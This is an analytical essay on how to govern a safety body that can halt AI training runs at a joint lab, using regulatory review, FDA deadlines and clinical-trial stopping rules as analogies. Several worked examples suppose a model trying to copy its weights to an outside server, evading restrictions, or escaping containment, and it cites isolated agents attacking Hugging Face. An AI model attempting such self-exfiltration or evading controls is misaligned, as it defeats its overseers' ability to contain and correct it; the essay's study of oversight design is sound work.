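If the agency decides alone, the president does best with one that is somewhat too committed to its mission. An agency with k = 2 finds many more problems, but its rules are so strict that their costs cancel out their benefits. If a reviewer sets the rule instead, the president can appoint this stricter agency and still get a sensible rule. The agency searches less than it would if it made the final decision, because it knows that the reviewer will weaken its proposals, so the best reviewer leans slightly towards the agency.

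Bubb and Warren prove that, under their assumptions, the president always does better with a reviewer than by leaving everything to the agency. They illustrate the theory with the creation of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) in 1970, but don't test it statistically. President Nixon's advisers had considered putting pollution control in a department that also managed natural resources. Their staff feared that developers would have more influence there than environmentalists, so Nixon created an agency with one mission. A year later, his budget office began to review the EPA's rules and had the agency tell states to consider the economic impact of their clean-air plans.

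The EPA proposed a much tighter limit on ozone in January 2010. The White House office that reviews regulations blocked it in September 2011, citing President Obama's concern about costs.

Before a safety body can decide anything, its staff must also gather evidence by designing tests, reading logs and following up odd results. People who care intensely about AI risk will probably do this more thoroughly, so under the model there is a reason to appoint them even if they would halt too many runs when left alone. This reason is weaker if the staff would work hard anyway, out of professional pride or fear of a disaster that might kill them too.

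### What the agency may hide

This design's main weakness is that the reviewer depends on the agency for information. In an extension of the model, a problem is either serious or minor, and the agency sometimes learns which. If the agency reports that the problem is minor, the reviewer sets a mild rule. If the agency reports nothing, the reviewer can't tell whether it knows, so the reviewer assumes a severity between the two and sets a stricter rule. A committed agency may prefer the stricter rule and so stay quiet even when it knows the problem is minor.

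Silence can also backfire by producing a rule that is too strict even for the agency. It therefore tells the truth if its values are close enough to the reviewer's. Let q be the share of problems that are serious, H the benefit of regulating a serious one and M the benefit of regulating a minor one. An agency that is keener on regulation than its reviewer will disclose everything only if its k is no more than

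k(reviewer) × (1 + q(H − M)/2M)

If half of all problems are serious, and a serious problem is twice as important as a minor one, the agency will tell the truth only if its k is at most 1.25 times the reviewer's. An agency with k = 2 would therefore hide good news from a reviewer with k = 1. If serious problems were six times as important, the limit would be 2.25, and the same agency would tell the truth. An agency is therefore most tempted to hide information that makes only a moderate difference.

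In a joint lab, a safety body could exploit this by reporting an alarming test result promptly and a reassuring one late or never. This would be harder if the reviewer had direct access to the test records or could hear evidence from the lab's managers, who have every reason to publicise good news.

In *Regulatory Quality Under Imperfect Oversight*, Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson (2007) model a reviewer that can only accept or reject an agency's rule and sees only some of the agency's work. Visible effort helps the agency win approval, so it has no reason to hide its work, but it spends too much time on what the reviewer can see and too little on the rest. A safety body might similarly write long reports for its reviewer when its staff would learn more from informal conversations with the engineers.

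They also find that this kind of review helps when an agency is lazy, but not much when its goals are wrong. If wrong goals are the only problem, society would do at least as well by either abolishing the review or banning the agency from regulating. Bubb and Warren are more optimistic, mainly because the president in their model chooses both the agency and the reviewer. The member states of a joint lab could do the same if they agreed on whom to appoint.

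A reviewer can also introduce bias. The White House office reviews an agency's decisions to act but not its decisions to do nothing, a limit its critics often complain about. Similarly, a reviewer that heard appeals only against halts could correct a safety body that was too cautious, but not one that let a dangerous training run continue.

### Three mandates for a joint lab

A joint lab's founders could write each design as a single sentence:

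- Safety only: "The safety body shall halt any training run that poses an unacceptable risk of serious harm to the public."
- Dual: "The safety body shall halt any training run that poses an unacceptable risk of serious harm to the public, and shall not unnecessarily limit the benefits of the lab's work."
- Reviewed: "The safety body shall halt any training run that poses an unacceptable risk of serious harm to the public, and an independent reviewer shall shorten or lift any halt that costs more than the harm it is expected to prevent."

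Suppose halfway through a run, the model tries to copy its weights to an outside server in 3 of 200 simulated tests. It may have a real tendency to escape, or it may have misread a badly worded instruction. The staff put the chance of a real tendency at 20%. Continuing the run has a 0.3% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster if the tendency is real, and a 0.01% chance if it isn't. Cancelling a harmless run costs $1 billion. Holding the run for a month costs $144 million in idle chips, and further tests would show whether the tendency is real.

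The average risk is 0.068%, a little below the 0.1% threshold, so if the only choices were to continue or cancel, the body should let the run continue. But the hold is better than either:

| Decision | Expected loss |
| --- | --- |
| Continue | $680 million |
| Cancel | $1 billion |
| Hold for a month, then cancel only if the tendency is real | $424 million |

Under the safety-only mandate, the decision depends on how the body interprets "unacceptable". It could cancel the run for fear of blame, or let it continue under pressure, without clearly breaking the rule. It could also choose the hold, but the lab would have no basis in the text for demanding it. If the body interpreted harm to the public as broadly as the FAA did with child seats, it could count patients who would die waiting for a delayed medical tool, but not lost income.

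Under the dual mandate, the lab can argue that a month of tests is better than cancelling, because it would provide nearly the same protection for less than half the expected loss. The word "unnecessarily" helps here, but less so if the managers then argue that the hold is unnecessary too, since the result is probably a misunderstanding. They could calculate the loss from the delay exactly, while the safety body would have only a rough guess at the risk. The clause makes needless halts easier to criticise, which is useful if too few people would otherwise complain. In a joint lab, where managers and governments would complain anyway, the clause might make the body more likely to miss dangers.

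With the reviewed mandate, the safety body could halt the run at once without estimating what the halt would cost. The reviewer would then compare the three options and limit the halt to a month, unless the tests confirmed the tendency. But if the staff discovered after one week that the instruction was to blame and said nothing, the hold would continue for three more weeks and waste about $100 million. And if the body had let the run continue, nobody would have asked the reviewer to examine that decision, although its expected loss is $256 million higher than that of the hold. The founders could fix this by letting the lab's technical staff appeal against decisions to continue.

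Much would depend on the reviewer. Michael Griffin had a schedule to keep when he reviewed his safety officers' objection to the 2006 shuttle launch, and a committee of the governments paying for the chips would face similar pressure. Partly for this reason, independent regulators such as the NRC were long exempt from White House review. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance, a think tank, lists political interference and mistakes by reviewers without technical expertise among the dangers of such review.

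A reviewer can also be slow. Trump extended White House review to the NRC in February 2025. Camacho reports that the commissioners were ready to publish a rule for fusion reactors that May, but it was still waiting in February 2026. If a halt stayed in force during the review, a reviewer that slow would add to the delay it was meant to prevent, at about $34 million a week in idle chips. But the model might escape if the run resumed before the reviewer ruled on the halt. It would be safer to keep the halt in force and give the reviewer a short deadline.

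## Performance review that counts both kinds of error

A reviewer who hears appeals can correct one bad halt at a time. The governments behind a joint lab would also want to know whether the safety body generally decides well, and whether it halts training too often or too rarely. To find out, they would have to count needless halts as well as missed dangers, and needless halts are much harder to count.

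### Why a halted run leaves no result

People usually find out eventually whether an approved run was safe, but never whether a cancelled one would have been. In the earlier example of 100 runs, the body halted about 12 and let about 88 continue, of which an average of 0.2 were dangerous. A reviewer who counted only observed harm would notice a disaster but not the ten or so needless halts. Such a review would reward overcaution, since a body that halted all 100 runs would get a perfect score. Similarly, a judge who denies bail never learns whether the defendant would have turned up for trial.

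A safety body's speed is much easier to measure than its errors. The FDA has worked to deadlines since 1992, and economists still disagree about whether the deadlines helped patients.

### Fees in exchange for speed

Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, drug companies pay the FDA to review their applications. The fee for an application with clinical data was $100,000 in 1993 and $573,500 in 2004. In return, the FDA agreed to review 90% of priority applications (those for drugs that promise a significant improvement) within six months, and 90% of the others within 12 months, later shortened to ten. Philipson and Sun (2007), in *Is the Food and Drug Administration Safe and Effective?*, point out that the agency commits only to act by the deadline, which it can do by approving a drug, refusing it or asking for changes.

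The average new drug took 28 months to win approval in 1987–92 and 16 months in 1997–2002. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Comments on FDA's PDUFA VIII Reauthorization Process* (2026), a letter from a business lobby that supports the fees, puts the current median at 12 months for standard applications and eight for priority ones. The current agreement expires on 30 September 2027. The FDA has already published its proposed commitments for the next five years, according to Akin's *PDUFA VIII Pushes Forward*.

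### Did faster reviews save lives?

*Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2005) estimated that the faster reviews gave patients the equivalent of 180,000 to 310,000 extra years of life and took away at most about 56,000. The published version, *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2008), lowered the minimum gain to 140,000.

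The researchers studied 662 new drugs that companies submitted between 1979 and 2002. Approval times were already falling by about 2% a year before the act, so they estimated how much faster the times fell afterwards, allowing for each drug's type and priority. They used this to estimate the later date on which each drug would probably have been approved without the act. For 284 drugs with sales data, they calculated how much value would have been lost if sales had started on that later date.

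Drug companies gained about $11 billion, after production costs and fees. The researchers couldn't measure patients' gains directly from sales figures, so they estimated a low and a high case. In the low case, companies capture a drug's whole benefit until its patent expires, and patients gain $7 billion after that. In the high case, patients also benefit during the patent and gain $19 billion in total. Adding the companies' gains gives $18 billion to $31 billion, and dividing by $100,000 per year of life gives 180,000 to 310,000 years.

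This calculation does not count patients who lived longer, so a drug that sold well but helped no one would appear as a large benefit. The result also depends on the dollar value assigned to a year of life. At $300,000, which the researchers also considered, the gain shrinks to between 60,000 and 103,000 years, and the low end is barely above the estimated loss.

To estimate the loss, Philipson and colleagues took the nine drugs that companies had submitted after the act and later withdrawn for safety reasons. They assumed that without the act the FDA would have refused all nine, and that none of the nine had helped anyone. Reports to the FDA linked the drugs to 3,252 deaths, or 55,601 lost years of life. They call this an extreme upper bound, and both assumptions push it upwards. But doctors and patients report side effects voluntarily, and for some kinds of drug they leave out more than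 nine in ten, which pushes the estimate down.

This matters most for Vioxx, an arthritis drug that its manufacturer withdrew in 2004 because it caused heart attacks. The voluntary reports mention 1,349 deaths. David Graham, an FDA scientist, and colleagues compared Californian patients on Vioxx with patients on similar painkillers, and estimated that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 140,000 serious heart attacks nationwide, 44% of them fatal, which would mean at least 38,720 deaths. At about 16 years of life lost per death, the total is about 627,000 years, more than ten times the supposed upper bound for all nine drugs.

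A 2024 recalculation using these figures turned the act's net benefit into a net loss of $1 billion to $201 billion. It attributes every Vioxx death to the faster reviews, but nobody knows whether a slower FDA would have refused the drug. If faster reviewing was responsible for only a tenth of the harm from Vioxx, the act still has a net benefit. With the lower death estimate and the other eight drugs left out, the net benefit disappears once that share reaches somewhere between 22% and 49%.

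The verdict on a decade of faster reviews therefore depends largely on one drug. A safety body's record could depend even more on one training run, so until that run happened, a review of only average speed and average harm would reveal little about how well the body was performing.

### What a deadline does to decisions

Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues reported in 2008 that drugs the FDA approved just before a deadline were more likely to turn out unsafe. The FDA found errors in their data, and Carpenter corrected some of them. According to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, the revised data showed that 15% of 88 drugs approved near a deadline were withdrawn or given a "black box" warning, the most serious kind on a drug's label, compared with 5% of 226 other drugs. These percentages amount to about 13 and 11 drugs, so a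 few disputed cases could change the result considerably.

The effect on timing is much clearer. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, studied 1,034 drugs approved since 1950. After 1992, a priority drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in its sixth month, when the deadline fell, as in its fourth. By the eighth month, the likelihood had dropped almost twelvefold. There was no such peak before the act. For standard drugs, the peak came in month 12 and moved to month 10 when the deadline did, which strongly suggests that the deadline caused it.

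Carpenter and colleagues argue that an agency under a deadline has to balance the penalty for missing it against the penalty for a poor decision. A missed deadline is visible at once, but the harm from a poor decision may take years to appear. The FDA also risked losing tens of millions of dollars in fees if it missed its deadlines. An agency may therefore cut short the last stage of a review, when staff settle the wording of warnings and plans for managing risks. In their data, drugs approved in the two months before a deadline had 3.3 times the odds of a later black box warning and 6.9 times the odds of a safety withdrawal.

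Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, in *Time Enough for Safety*, reply that these results come from data errors and from leaving out other differences between the drugs. After correcting both problems, they find no robust or statistically significant link. Nardinelli was an economist at the FDA, so he had a stake in the answer, but Carpenter had already needed to correct his own figures once.

Olson (2008), in *The risk we bear*, looked at the length of the review instead of its distance from a deadline, for drugs approved between 1990 and 2001. The main figures come from *Faster new drug review is linked to more adverse drug reactions*, a summary by AHRQ, a US health agency that helped fund the research. A review ten months shorter was associated with 12% more reports of serious reactions in a drug's first two years and 11% more reported deaths. The average drug had about 57 reported deaths,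 so 11% is about six more. Olson cautions that this increase has to be weighed against the benefits of getting the drug sooner.

*Do Faster FDA Drug Reviews Adversely Affect Patient Safety?* (Grabowski, 2008) found no link between review time and serious reactions after controlling for how novel a drug was and how long it had been on sale abroad. Both studies found that drugs reaching Americans soon after their launch elsewhere had more serious reactions. So waiting probably does reveal some dangers, but partly because patients abroad are taking the drug in the meantime. A halted training run has no comparable group of users, so a safety body would have to use the time for tests.

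A deadline could prevent the body from finishing its tests. In the earlier example of a model that sometimes tried to copy its weights, the best choice was to hold the run for a month of tests. Suppose the tests take six weeks but the body must decide after four. Letting the run continue at that point has an expected loss of $680 million. Two more weeks of testing would cost about $68 million in idle chips but bring the total expected loss from then on to about $350 million, so the deadline would nearly double the expected loss. The deadline could also lead the body to cancel the run, since refusing would meet it too. Carpenter and colleagues could not study mistaken refusals, because the FDA doesn't consistently release data on the drugs it turns down.

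Abolishing formal deadlines might not end the rush. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2021) found that drug approvals around the world surge in December, at the ends of months and before national holidays, even where no rule rewards it. Regulators apparently like to finish pending work before these dates, and the drugs they approve then have more serious side effects.

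Setting a target also draws resources toward it. The National Academies found that the growth in fee-funded FDA staff had gone largely into shortening reviews rather than into the agency's full range of work. If a joint lab measured only the speed of its safety body, added staff could likewise go mostly into faster reviews.

### Comparing one group of reviewers with another

Another way to judge an agency is to compare its parts. DiMasi, Milne and Tabarrok (2014), in *An FDA Report Card*, compared 12 of the FDA's review divisions, each of which handles drugs for particular diseases. Their data cover 184 drugs approved from 2004 to 2012. Four of the divisions illustrate the range:

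| Division | Average days to approval | First reviews finished on time | Review rounds per drug |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Oncology | 204 | 96% | 1.04 |
| Gastroenterology | 395 | 77% | 1.23 |
| Psychiatry | 500 | 100% | 2.00 |
| Cardiovascular and renal | 769 | 80% | 1.60 |

The psychiatry division met every deadline but took 500 days on average, because a typical drug needed two rounds of review. The gastroenterology division missed the most deadlines but was still the third fastest of the 12. Someone judging speed only by deadlines would have wrongly ranked psychiatry as faster.

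DiMasi and colleagues gave each division points for a heavy workload and for fast results. Oncology did very well, with nearly twice the average number of experimental drugs per staff member. The cardiovascular division, whose slowness Schmidt had complained about decades earlier, ranked near the bottom. The researchers wrote for a think tank that wants faster approvals, and they concluded that the slow divisions could copy the fast ones without making drugs less safe.

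Their evidence on speed is stronger than their evidence on safety. They counted warnings on the original labels and the follow-up studies each division demanded, which measure the FDA's precautions rather than harm to patients. Oncology also had good reasons to be quick, since most of its drugs had priority status and calculations by Montazerhodjat and Lo support a more lenient standard for deadly cancers. But a priority deadline is only four months shorter than a standard one, while the gap between the fastest and slowest divisions was almost 19 months.

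A joint lab could make a fairer comparison by dividing its safety body into two panels and assigning runs to them at random. If one panel then halted far more runs, that couldn't be because it was assigned more dangerous ones, except by chance. Random assignment would also stop the lab from choosing the more lenient panel. In a 2003 government survey, one drug company said firms might shop around among FDA divisions in this way.

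If two panels each reviewed 30 training runs, and one halted six while the other halted three, chance could easily explain the difference. Even if the panels always agreed, both might be overcautious.

### Scoring the body's own probabilities

A safety body could record, with each decision, its estimate of the probability that the run would do serious harm if it continued. Reviewers could then identify some overcaution without knowing what the run would have done. If the correct threshold for halting is 0.1% and the body halts a run that it estimates has a 0.02% chance of serious harm, the halt is a mistake by the body's own estimate.

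An official who wanted to halt the run anyway could write down 0.2% instead. To discourage this, a reviewer needs to check the probabilities against what happens. A common measure is the Brier score. For each forecast, the reviewer takes the difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), squares it, and then averages the squares across all forecasts. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

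Suppose the body forecasts whether each of four models will try to get round its restrictions in a final test. It says 10%, 20%, 70% and 5%, and only the third model does. The score is

(0.1² + 0.2² + 0.3² + 0.05²) / 4 = 0.036

The Brier score rewards honesty. If an official believes that the probability is q but reports r, the score the official should expect is

(r − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first part is smallest when r equals q, and the second doesn't depend on the report. Exaggerating or playing down the danger therefore makes the expected score worse.

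This works only for forecasts that somebody can check. If the body permanently halts a run, it can exaggerate that run's danger without lowering its score. It could also improve its average by adding easy forecasts, so someone else should choose the questions.

The score also doesn't reflect what errors cost. In the example of 100 runs, with a missed danger costing $100 billion, following the test saved about $68 billion compared with halting everything. If a reviewer could see what all 100 runs would have done, a body that used the test would have an expected Brier score of 0.0172, and one that ignored it and said 2% every time would score 0.0196. The test would improve the score by only 12%, despite the money it saved.

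### Why rare disasters make scores slow to mean anything

Someone who approves 12 runs a year, each with a 0.1% chance of disaster, has about a 94% chance of a clean record after five years. A careless body that approved the same number of runs, each with a 1% chance of disaster, would still have about a 55% chance of a clean record. A reviewer who initially thinks a body is equally likely to be careful or careless, and then sees a clean five-year record, should be only 63% confident that it is careful.

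The Brier score can favour the less accurate body. If every run carries a 1% risk, an accurate body will say 1% and a complacent one might say 0.1%. Until something goes wrong, the complacent body scores better on every run because its forecasts are closer to zero. Over 60 runs, it is more likely than not that nothing will go wrong. The accurate body would need roughly 1,000 runs, or more than 80 years, for about a 95% chance of having the better score.

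Drug regulators have the same difficulty, even though they have far more cases. Philipson and colleagues found that the FDA's withdrawal rate was about the same before and after the 1992 act, but warned that their test could easily have missed a real change because only 2% to 3% of drugs were withdrawn.

Reviewers can learn faster by scoring forecasts of more common events, such as failed safety tests or attempts by a model to get round its restrictions. If such an event happens in 20% of runs, and one body forecasts 20% each time while another forecasts 40%, the accurate body has about a 95% chance of having the better score after 45 runs, or less than four years. A body that can't predict failed tests probably shouldn't be trusted with anything harder, though success at this doesn't guarantee that it can predict disasters.

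### Finishing some of the halted runs

Resuming some halted runs under containment is the most direct way to find out whether the halts were needless. The lab would reload the checkpoint on computers with no outside connection, let a small team finish the training, and see whether the danger appeared. The body would first record how likely it thought the danger was to appear, so that a reviewer could score its forecasts for halted runs too. Someone outside the body should pick the runs at random, since the body might pick those most likely to prove it right.

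Containment can fail, as it did when OpenAI's supposedly isolated agents attacked Hugging Face. In the example of 100 runs, a flagged run had about a 16% chance of being dangerous. If containment failed one time in 100 and a missed danger cost $100 billion, resuming the run would have an expected loss of about $160 million. That risk may be worth taking, because there is an 84% chance that the run is harmless, in which case the lab can recover much of the $1 billion that the halt would have wasted. If a missed danger cost $1 trillion, the expected loss would be $1.6 billion, more than the lab could recover.

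The lab should therefore leave the most alarming runs halted. But the runs it can safely resume are likely to be the more harmless ones, so the sample will make the body look more overcautious than it is. The body could also avoid scrutiny of its weakest decisions by claiming that those runs are too dangerous to resume. An outside expert could rule on such claims, and the reviewer could track whether the share of excluded runs was growing.

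The sample would be small here too. If the lab resumed five halted runs and one proved dangerous, the true share of dangerous runs among all those it could resume might be anywhere from under 1% to over 70%. A harmless result is also weaker evidence than it seems, because a model that does nothing wrong on an isolated computer might have behaved differently with internet access.

### Having outsiders judge the same cases blind

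The governments could instead ask outside experts to judge a sample of past decisions again. The experts would see the evidence the body had at the time, but not what it decided or what happened next. They would record their own estimate of the probability of serious harm and say whether they would have halted the run. Hiding the outcome is essential because people tend to judge even a reasonable decision more harshly when they know it turned out badly.

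The sample has to include approvals. A Cato Institute proposal for dealing with rushed decisions would have regulators put some drugs approved in busy periods into a "holding tank" and review them again before final approval. That would catch bad approvals but not bad refusals. The FDA's proposed commitments from 2027 include an independent assessment of first reviews, which the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports because it thinks the agency turns down too many drugs it later approves. But a later approval doesn't prove that the first refusal was wrong, since the company may have fixed a real problem in between.

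Because halts are rarer than approvals, the reviewer also has to scale up the sample results to cover all the body's decisions. Suppose the body halted 12 runs and approved 88, and the experts examine ten of each. They would have reversed four of the halts and one of the approvals. Scaled up, that is about five halts and nine approvals, so the experts would have reversed more approvals than halts, even though the unscaled sample suggests overcaution.

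If a needless halt costs $1 billion and a missed danger $100 billion, the correct threshold for halting is a risk of about 1%. Suppose the experts put the risk at 0.5% for each halt they would have reversed and at 2% for each approval they would have reversed. By their estimates, each of those halts added about $0.5 billion to the expected loss, or $2.4 billion in all, and each of those approvals added about $1 billion, or $9 billion in all. On these figures the body's larger fault was being too lax, although the experts would have reversed only one approval in a sample of ten, which is far too little evidence to be sure.

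Blind re-judging gives results within months and doesn't require anyone to run a dangerous model. But it measures whether experts agree with the body, not whether the body was right. If the experts belong to the same school of thought, they may share its mistakes. Giving some files to two separate groups would help. If the groups disagree with each other about three halts in ten, their disagreement with the body about four in ten is little evidence that the body was wrong.

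The body's staff could also influence the result by writing up each case so that their decision looked like the only sensible one. The experts should therefore see the original test records as well as the body's written reasons. The lab's managers and technical staff should also be able to add evidence, but only at the time of the decision, because anything they wrote later might reveal how the run turned out.

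## Stopping criteria fixed in advance

Reviewing a safety body's past decisions can improve its later ones, but it can't settle what to do about a training run already under way. Before a run begins, the governments behind a joint lab could settle part of that question by agreeing on which test results will halt the run.

NASA had no such rule for the temperature of the shuttle's booster joints. On a call the night before the Challenger launch, Thiokol's engineers asked for a minimum of 53°F, and Mulloy objected that they were proposing a new launch criterion so late. By then everyone on the call knew that a 53°F minimum would postpone Challenger, and who would have to explain the delay.

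Before a training run begins, the lab has spent little on it and nobody knows whether it will meet the stopping criteria. The governments, the managers and the safety body can then discuss how many needless halts they would accept to prevent one missed danger, without anyone defending a particular decision. An official who later halts the run can point out that the managers agreed to the rule. This protection is partial, because everyone who signs the criteria can foresee being blamed for them. The agreed rule also makes it easier to excuse an official who let a run continue under it if an accident follows.

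### Monitoring committees in clinical trials

For decades, medical researchers have set stopping criteria for trials in advance. A data monitoring committee is a small group of doctors and statisticians who follow a trial in progress. In many trials the patients, their doctors and the sponsoring company don't know who is getting the new drug, but the committee can compare the results of patients who get it with those of patients who don't. It can advise stopping because the drug is doing harm, because it clearly works, or because the trial is unlikely to show a benefit even if it continues (futility).

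*SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline on what trial plans should contain, recommends that researchers state in advance how independent the monitoring committee is, what its stopping guidelines are and who makes the final decision. The committee often doesn't make that decision itself. In *Protocol for a randomised controlled trial of treatment of asymptomatic candidiasis*, a plan for a trial in pregnant women, the committee watches for harm and recommends whether to continue, but the trial's steering group decides. A safety body with a veto would therefore have more power than this committee.

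A joint lab couldn't copy the secrecy exactly, because its own engineers would see most of the results first. But the safety body could keep its test questions secret, so the lab couldn't train a model to pass them.

### Why stopping early takes stronger evidence

Researchers usually accept a 5% chance of declaring a difference between two equally good treatments. If they check the results several times and stop at the first statistically significant one, the chance of such a false positive rises. In *Approaches to analyzing binary data for large-scale A/B testing*, the false positive rate rose above 8% with two checks and to about 11% with four. In theory, five equally spaced checks raise it to 14%.

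Group-sequential boundaries solve this by demanding stronger evidence at each look, so that the total risk stays at 5%. *Essential statistical principles of clinical trials of pain treatments* describes the best-known versions. The Pocock boundary is the same at every look, while the O'Brien-Fleming boundary is very strict at first and relaxes later. With K equally spaced looks, the O'Brien-Fleming boundary at look k is

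z = C × √(K/k)

where z is the difference between the groups, measured in standard errors, and C is a constant that keeps the total risk at 5%. For five looks, C is 2.04:

| Look | Share of data | O'Brien-Fleming boundary (z) | Chance of passing it at this look if the treatments are equal | Pocock boundary (z) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 20% | 4.56 | 0.0005% | 2.41 |
| 2 | 40% | 3.23 | 0.13% | 2.41 |
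| 3 | 60% | 2.63 | 0.84% | 2.41 |
| 4 | 80% | 2.28 | 2.3% | 2.41 |
| 5 | 100% | 2.04 | 4.1% | 2.41 |

Suppose someone uses the O'Brien-Fleming rule to test whether a coin is biased, tossing it 500 times and checking after every 100. They call the coin biased if heads or tails leads by at least 46 at any check. After 100 tosses that takes a lopsided 73 to 27, but after 500 it takes only 273 to 227. A single check at the end would have required a lead of 44, so checking early raises the required lead by only 2.

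The choice of stopping boundary can determine whether a trial continues. *Adaptive designs in randomized clinical trials* reanalysed a trial in multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, using the ratio between the rates at which patients got worse or died on the two treatments. At the second look, the ratio under the O'Brien-Fleming design was 0.87, just below the futility limit of 0.88, so the trial would have continued. Under the Pocock design, the ratio was 0.88 and the limit was 0.85, so the trial would have stopped. If researchers could choose the boundary after seeing the results, they could choose whether the trial stopped.

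### One trial stopped for harm, and one perhaps stopped too soon

In April 1989 the monitoring committee of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial recommended stopping two drugs, encainide and flecainide. Doctors were prescribing them after heart attacks to suppress irregular heartbeats, believing this saved lives. After an average of ten months, 56 of 730 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 22 of 725 on a placebo.

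That difference has a z-score of about 3.9, which would cross the O'Brien-Fleming boundary at the second of five looks but not at the first. A trial that followed this boundary at the first look would keep giving patients a drug that appeared to be killing them, which would be hard to defend. Many trials therefore require less evidence to stop for harm than for success, and a safety body should probably do the same.

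The JUPITER trial tested rosuvastatin, a cholesterol drug, in 17,802 people who did not have high cholesterol. The trial stopped in 2008 after a median of 1.9 years, about half the time planned, because 142 people on the drug had suffered a heart attack, stroke or similar event, compared with 251 on the placebo. Michel de Lorgeril and other critics argued that the early stop had probably exaggerated the benefit and left too little time to learn about harm. Doctors had reported diabetes in 270 people on the drug and 216 on the placebo.

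A trial is most likely to stop early when chance has made the effect look larger than it is. Similarly, a safety body that acts on its first alarming result will tend to overestimate the danger. This is a reason to retest the model before cancelling a run.

### Setting boundaries for a training run

Suppose the body runs five rounds of 200 simulated tests during a training run. In each test, a harmless model has a 0.5% chance of trying to copy its weights because it misreads an instruction. If three attempts in any round trigger a hold, the body has a 34% chance of holding the harmless run at some point. If a hold requires four attempts, the chance is 9%.

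The higher limit gives less protection. A dangerous model that makes an attempt in 3% of tests would trigger a hold in the first round 94% of the time with a limit of three, and 85% with a limit of four. A second round would catch most of the rest, provided the model hadn't escaped in the meantime. The founders could weigh these figures calmly before the run, but doing so would be much harder once a model had made three attempts.

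Criteria can also determine when a hold ends, which would ease the worry that a pause may never end. If the held model makes no attempts in 300 further tests, the body can be about 95% confident that its true rate of attempts is below 1%. The body could also use a futility rule, under which it stops testing and decides if no likely result would change the decision.

### Developers' thresholds and tests that can't rule danger out

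AI companies already publish similar criteria, called capability thresholds. Each threshold describes an ability, such as significantly helping someone with basic training to make a biological weapon, and the developer promises stronger safeguards if a model reaches it. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares 12 developers' policies and lists these thresholds among their common elements, along with conditions for halting deployment. Reaching a threshold usually triggers stronger safeguards, and the developer has to stop only if those safeguards aren't ready by then.

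In 2025 Anthropic's policy required stronger safeguards unless the company had determined that a model was far enough below a threshold. That May, Anthropic applied the safeguards it called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) to its new model, Claude Opus 4, without having determined whether the model needed them. The safeguards made the model harder to misuse for catastrophic harm and its weights harder to steal. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had begun preparing them even though its previous model did not need them. It could therefore release Opus 4 with the safeguards instead of holding it back.

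Extra safeguards are usually much less disruptive than a halt, so under the halting threshold formula they are justified at a lower probability of harm. A joint lab could similarly assign less disruptive responses to ambiguous results and reserve halts for worse ones.

Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model with "High" capability can't be released until the company has sufficiently reduced the risk. A model that reaches the highest threshold, "Critical", also needs safeguards during development. Fortune (2026) quotes the company's promise to "halt further development" at that level until it has specified adequate safeguards.

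On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, a then-unreleased model (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), the training OpenAI paused that month included its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites the Astra finding and the attack on Hugging Face as reasons for strengthening safeguards.

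*OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, 2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting its safety framework, most of which dated from 2023, because its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds. A company that can rewrite its criteria when a model meets them hasn't really fixed them in advance, though the old rules may well have needed replacing. Researchers running a trial, by contrast, can change the number and timing of interim looks at the data only if the total chance of a false positive stays within a limit they set at the start.

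### Anthropic's threshold for accelerating research

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains a threshold for AI that automates AI research. A model meets it if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The company can also meet it through a dramatic acceleration, which has several conditions:

- Anthropic must "observe or expect" AI capabilities to improve at twice the rate it would see without significant help from AI, and at twice the fastest sustained rate it has seen without such help.
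- It must be plausible that automation is responsible for much of the doubling.
- The trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

At twice the normal rate, two years' progress happens in one. If a normal year multiplied the effective scale of training by 9, a year at twice the rate would multiply it by 81.

On 10 November 2026 Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models", not on what it had observed from current ones. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compares this with the company's earlier filings. In October the company had warned that it might not notice a large acceleration until afterwards, and a week later it added that this had already happened. Waiting for measurements could therefore mean acting too late.

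The measurements were also very close to the threshold. Zinner reports that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 times from figures in Anthropic's private August risk report, against a threshold of 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that models had crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the researchers involved leaned towards thinking they had not. When a result is this close, the decision still depends mostly on judgment.

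A criterion based on expectations allows earlier action but is harder for outsiders to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence it found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. According to Zinner, the withheld material included forecasts for future models. Under a similar rule, a cautious safety body could halt almost any run by forecasting something alarming, and a lax one could let runs continue by forecasting that all was well.

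### Whether meeting a threshold means pausing

According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic promised in its early policy to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. It rewrote the policy in February 2026, arguing that if one developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

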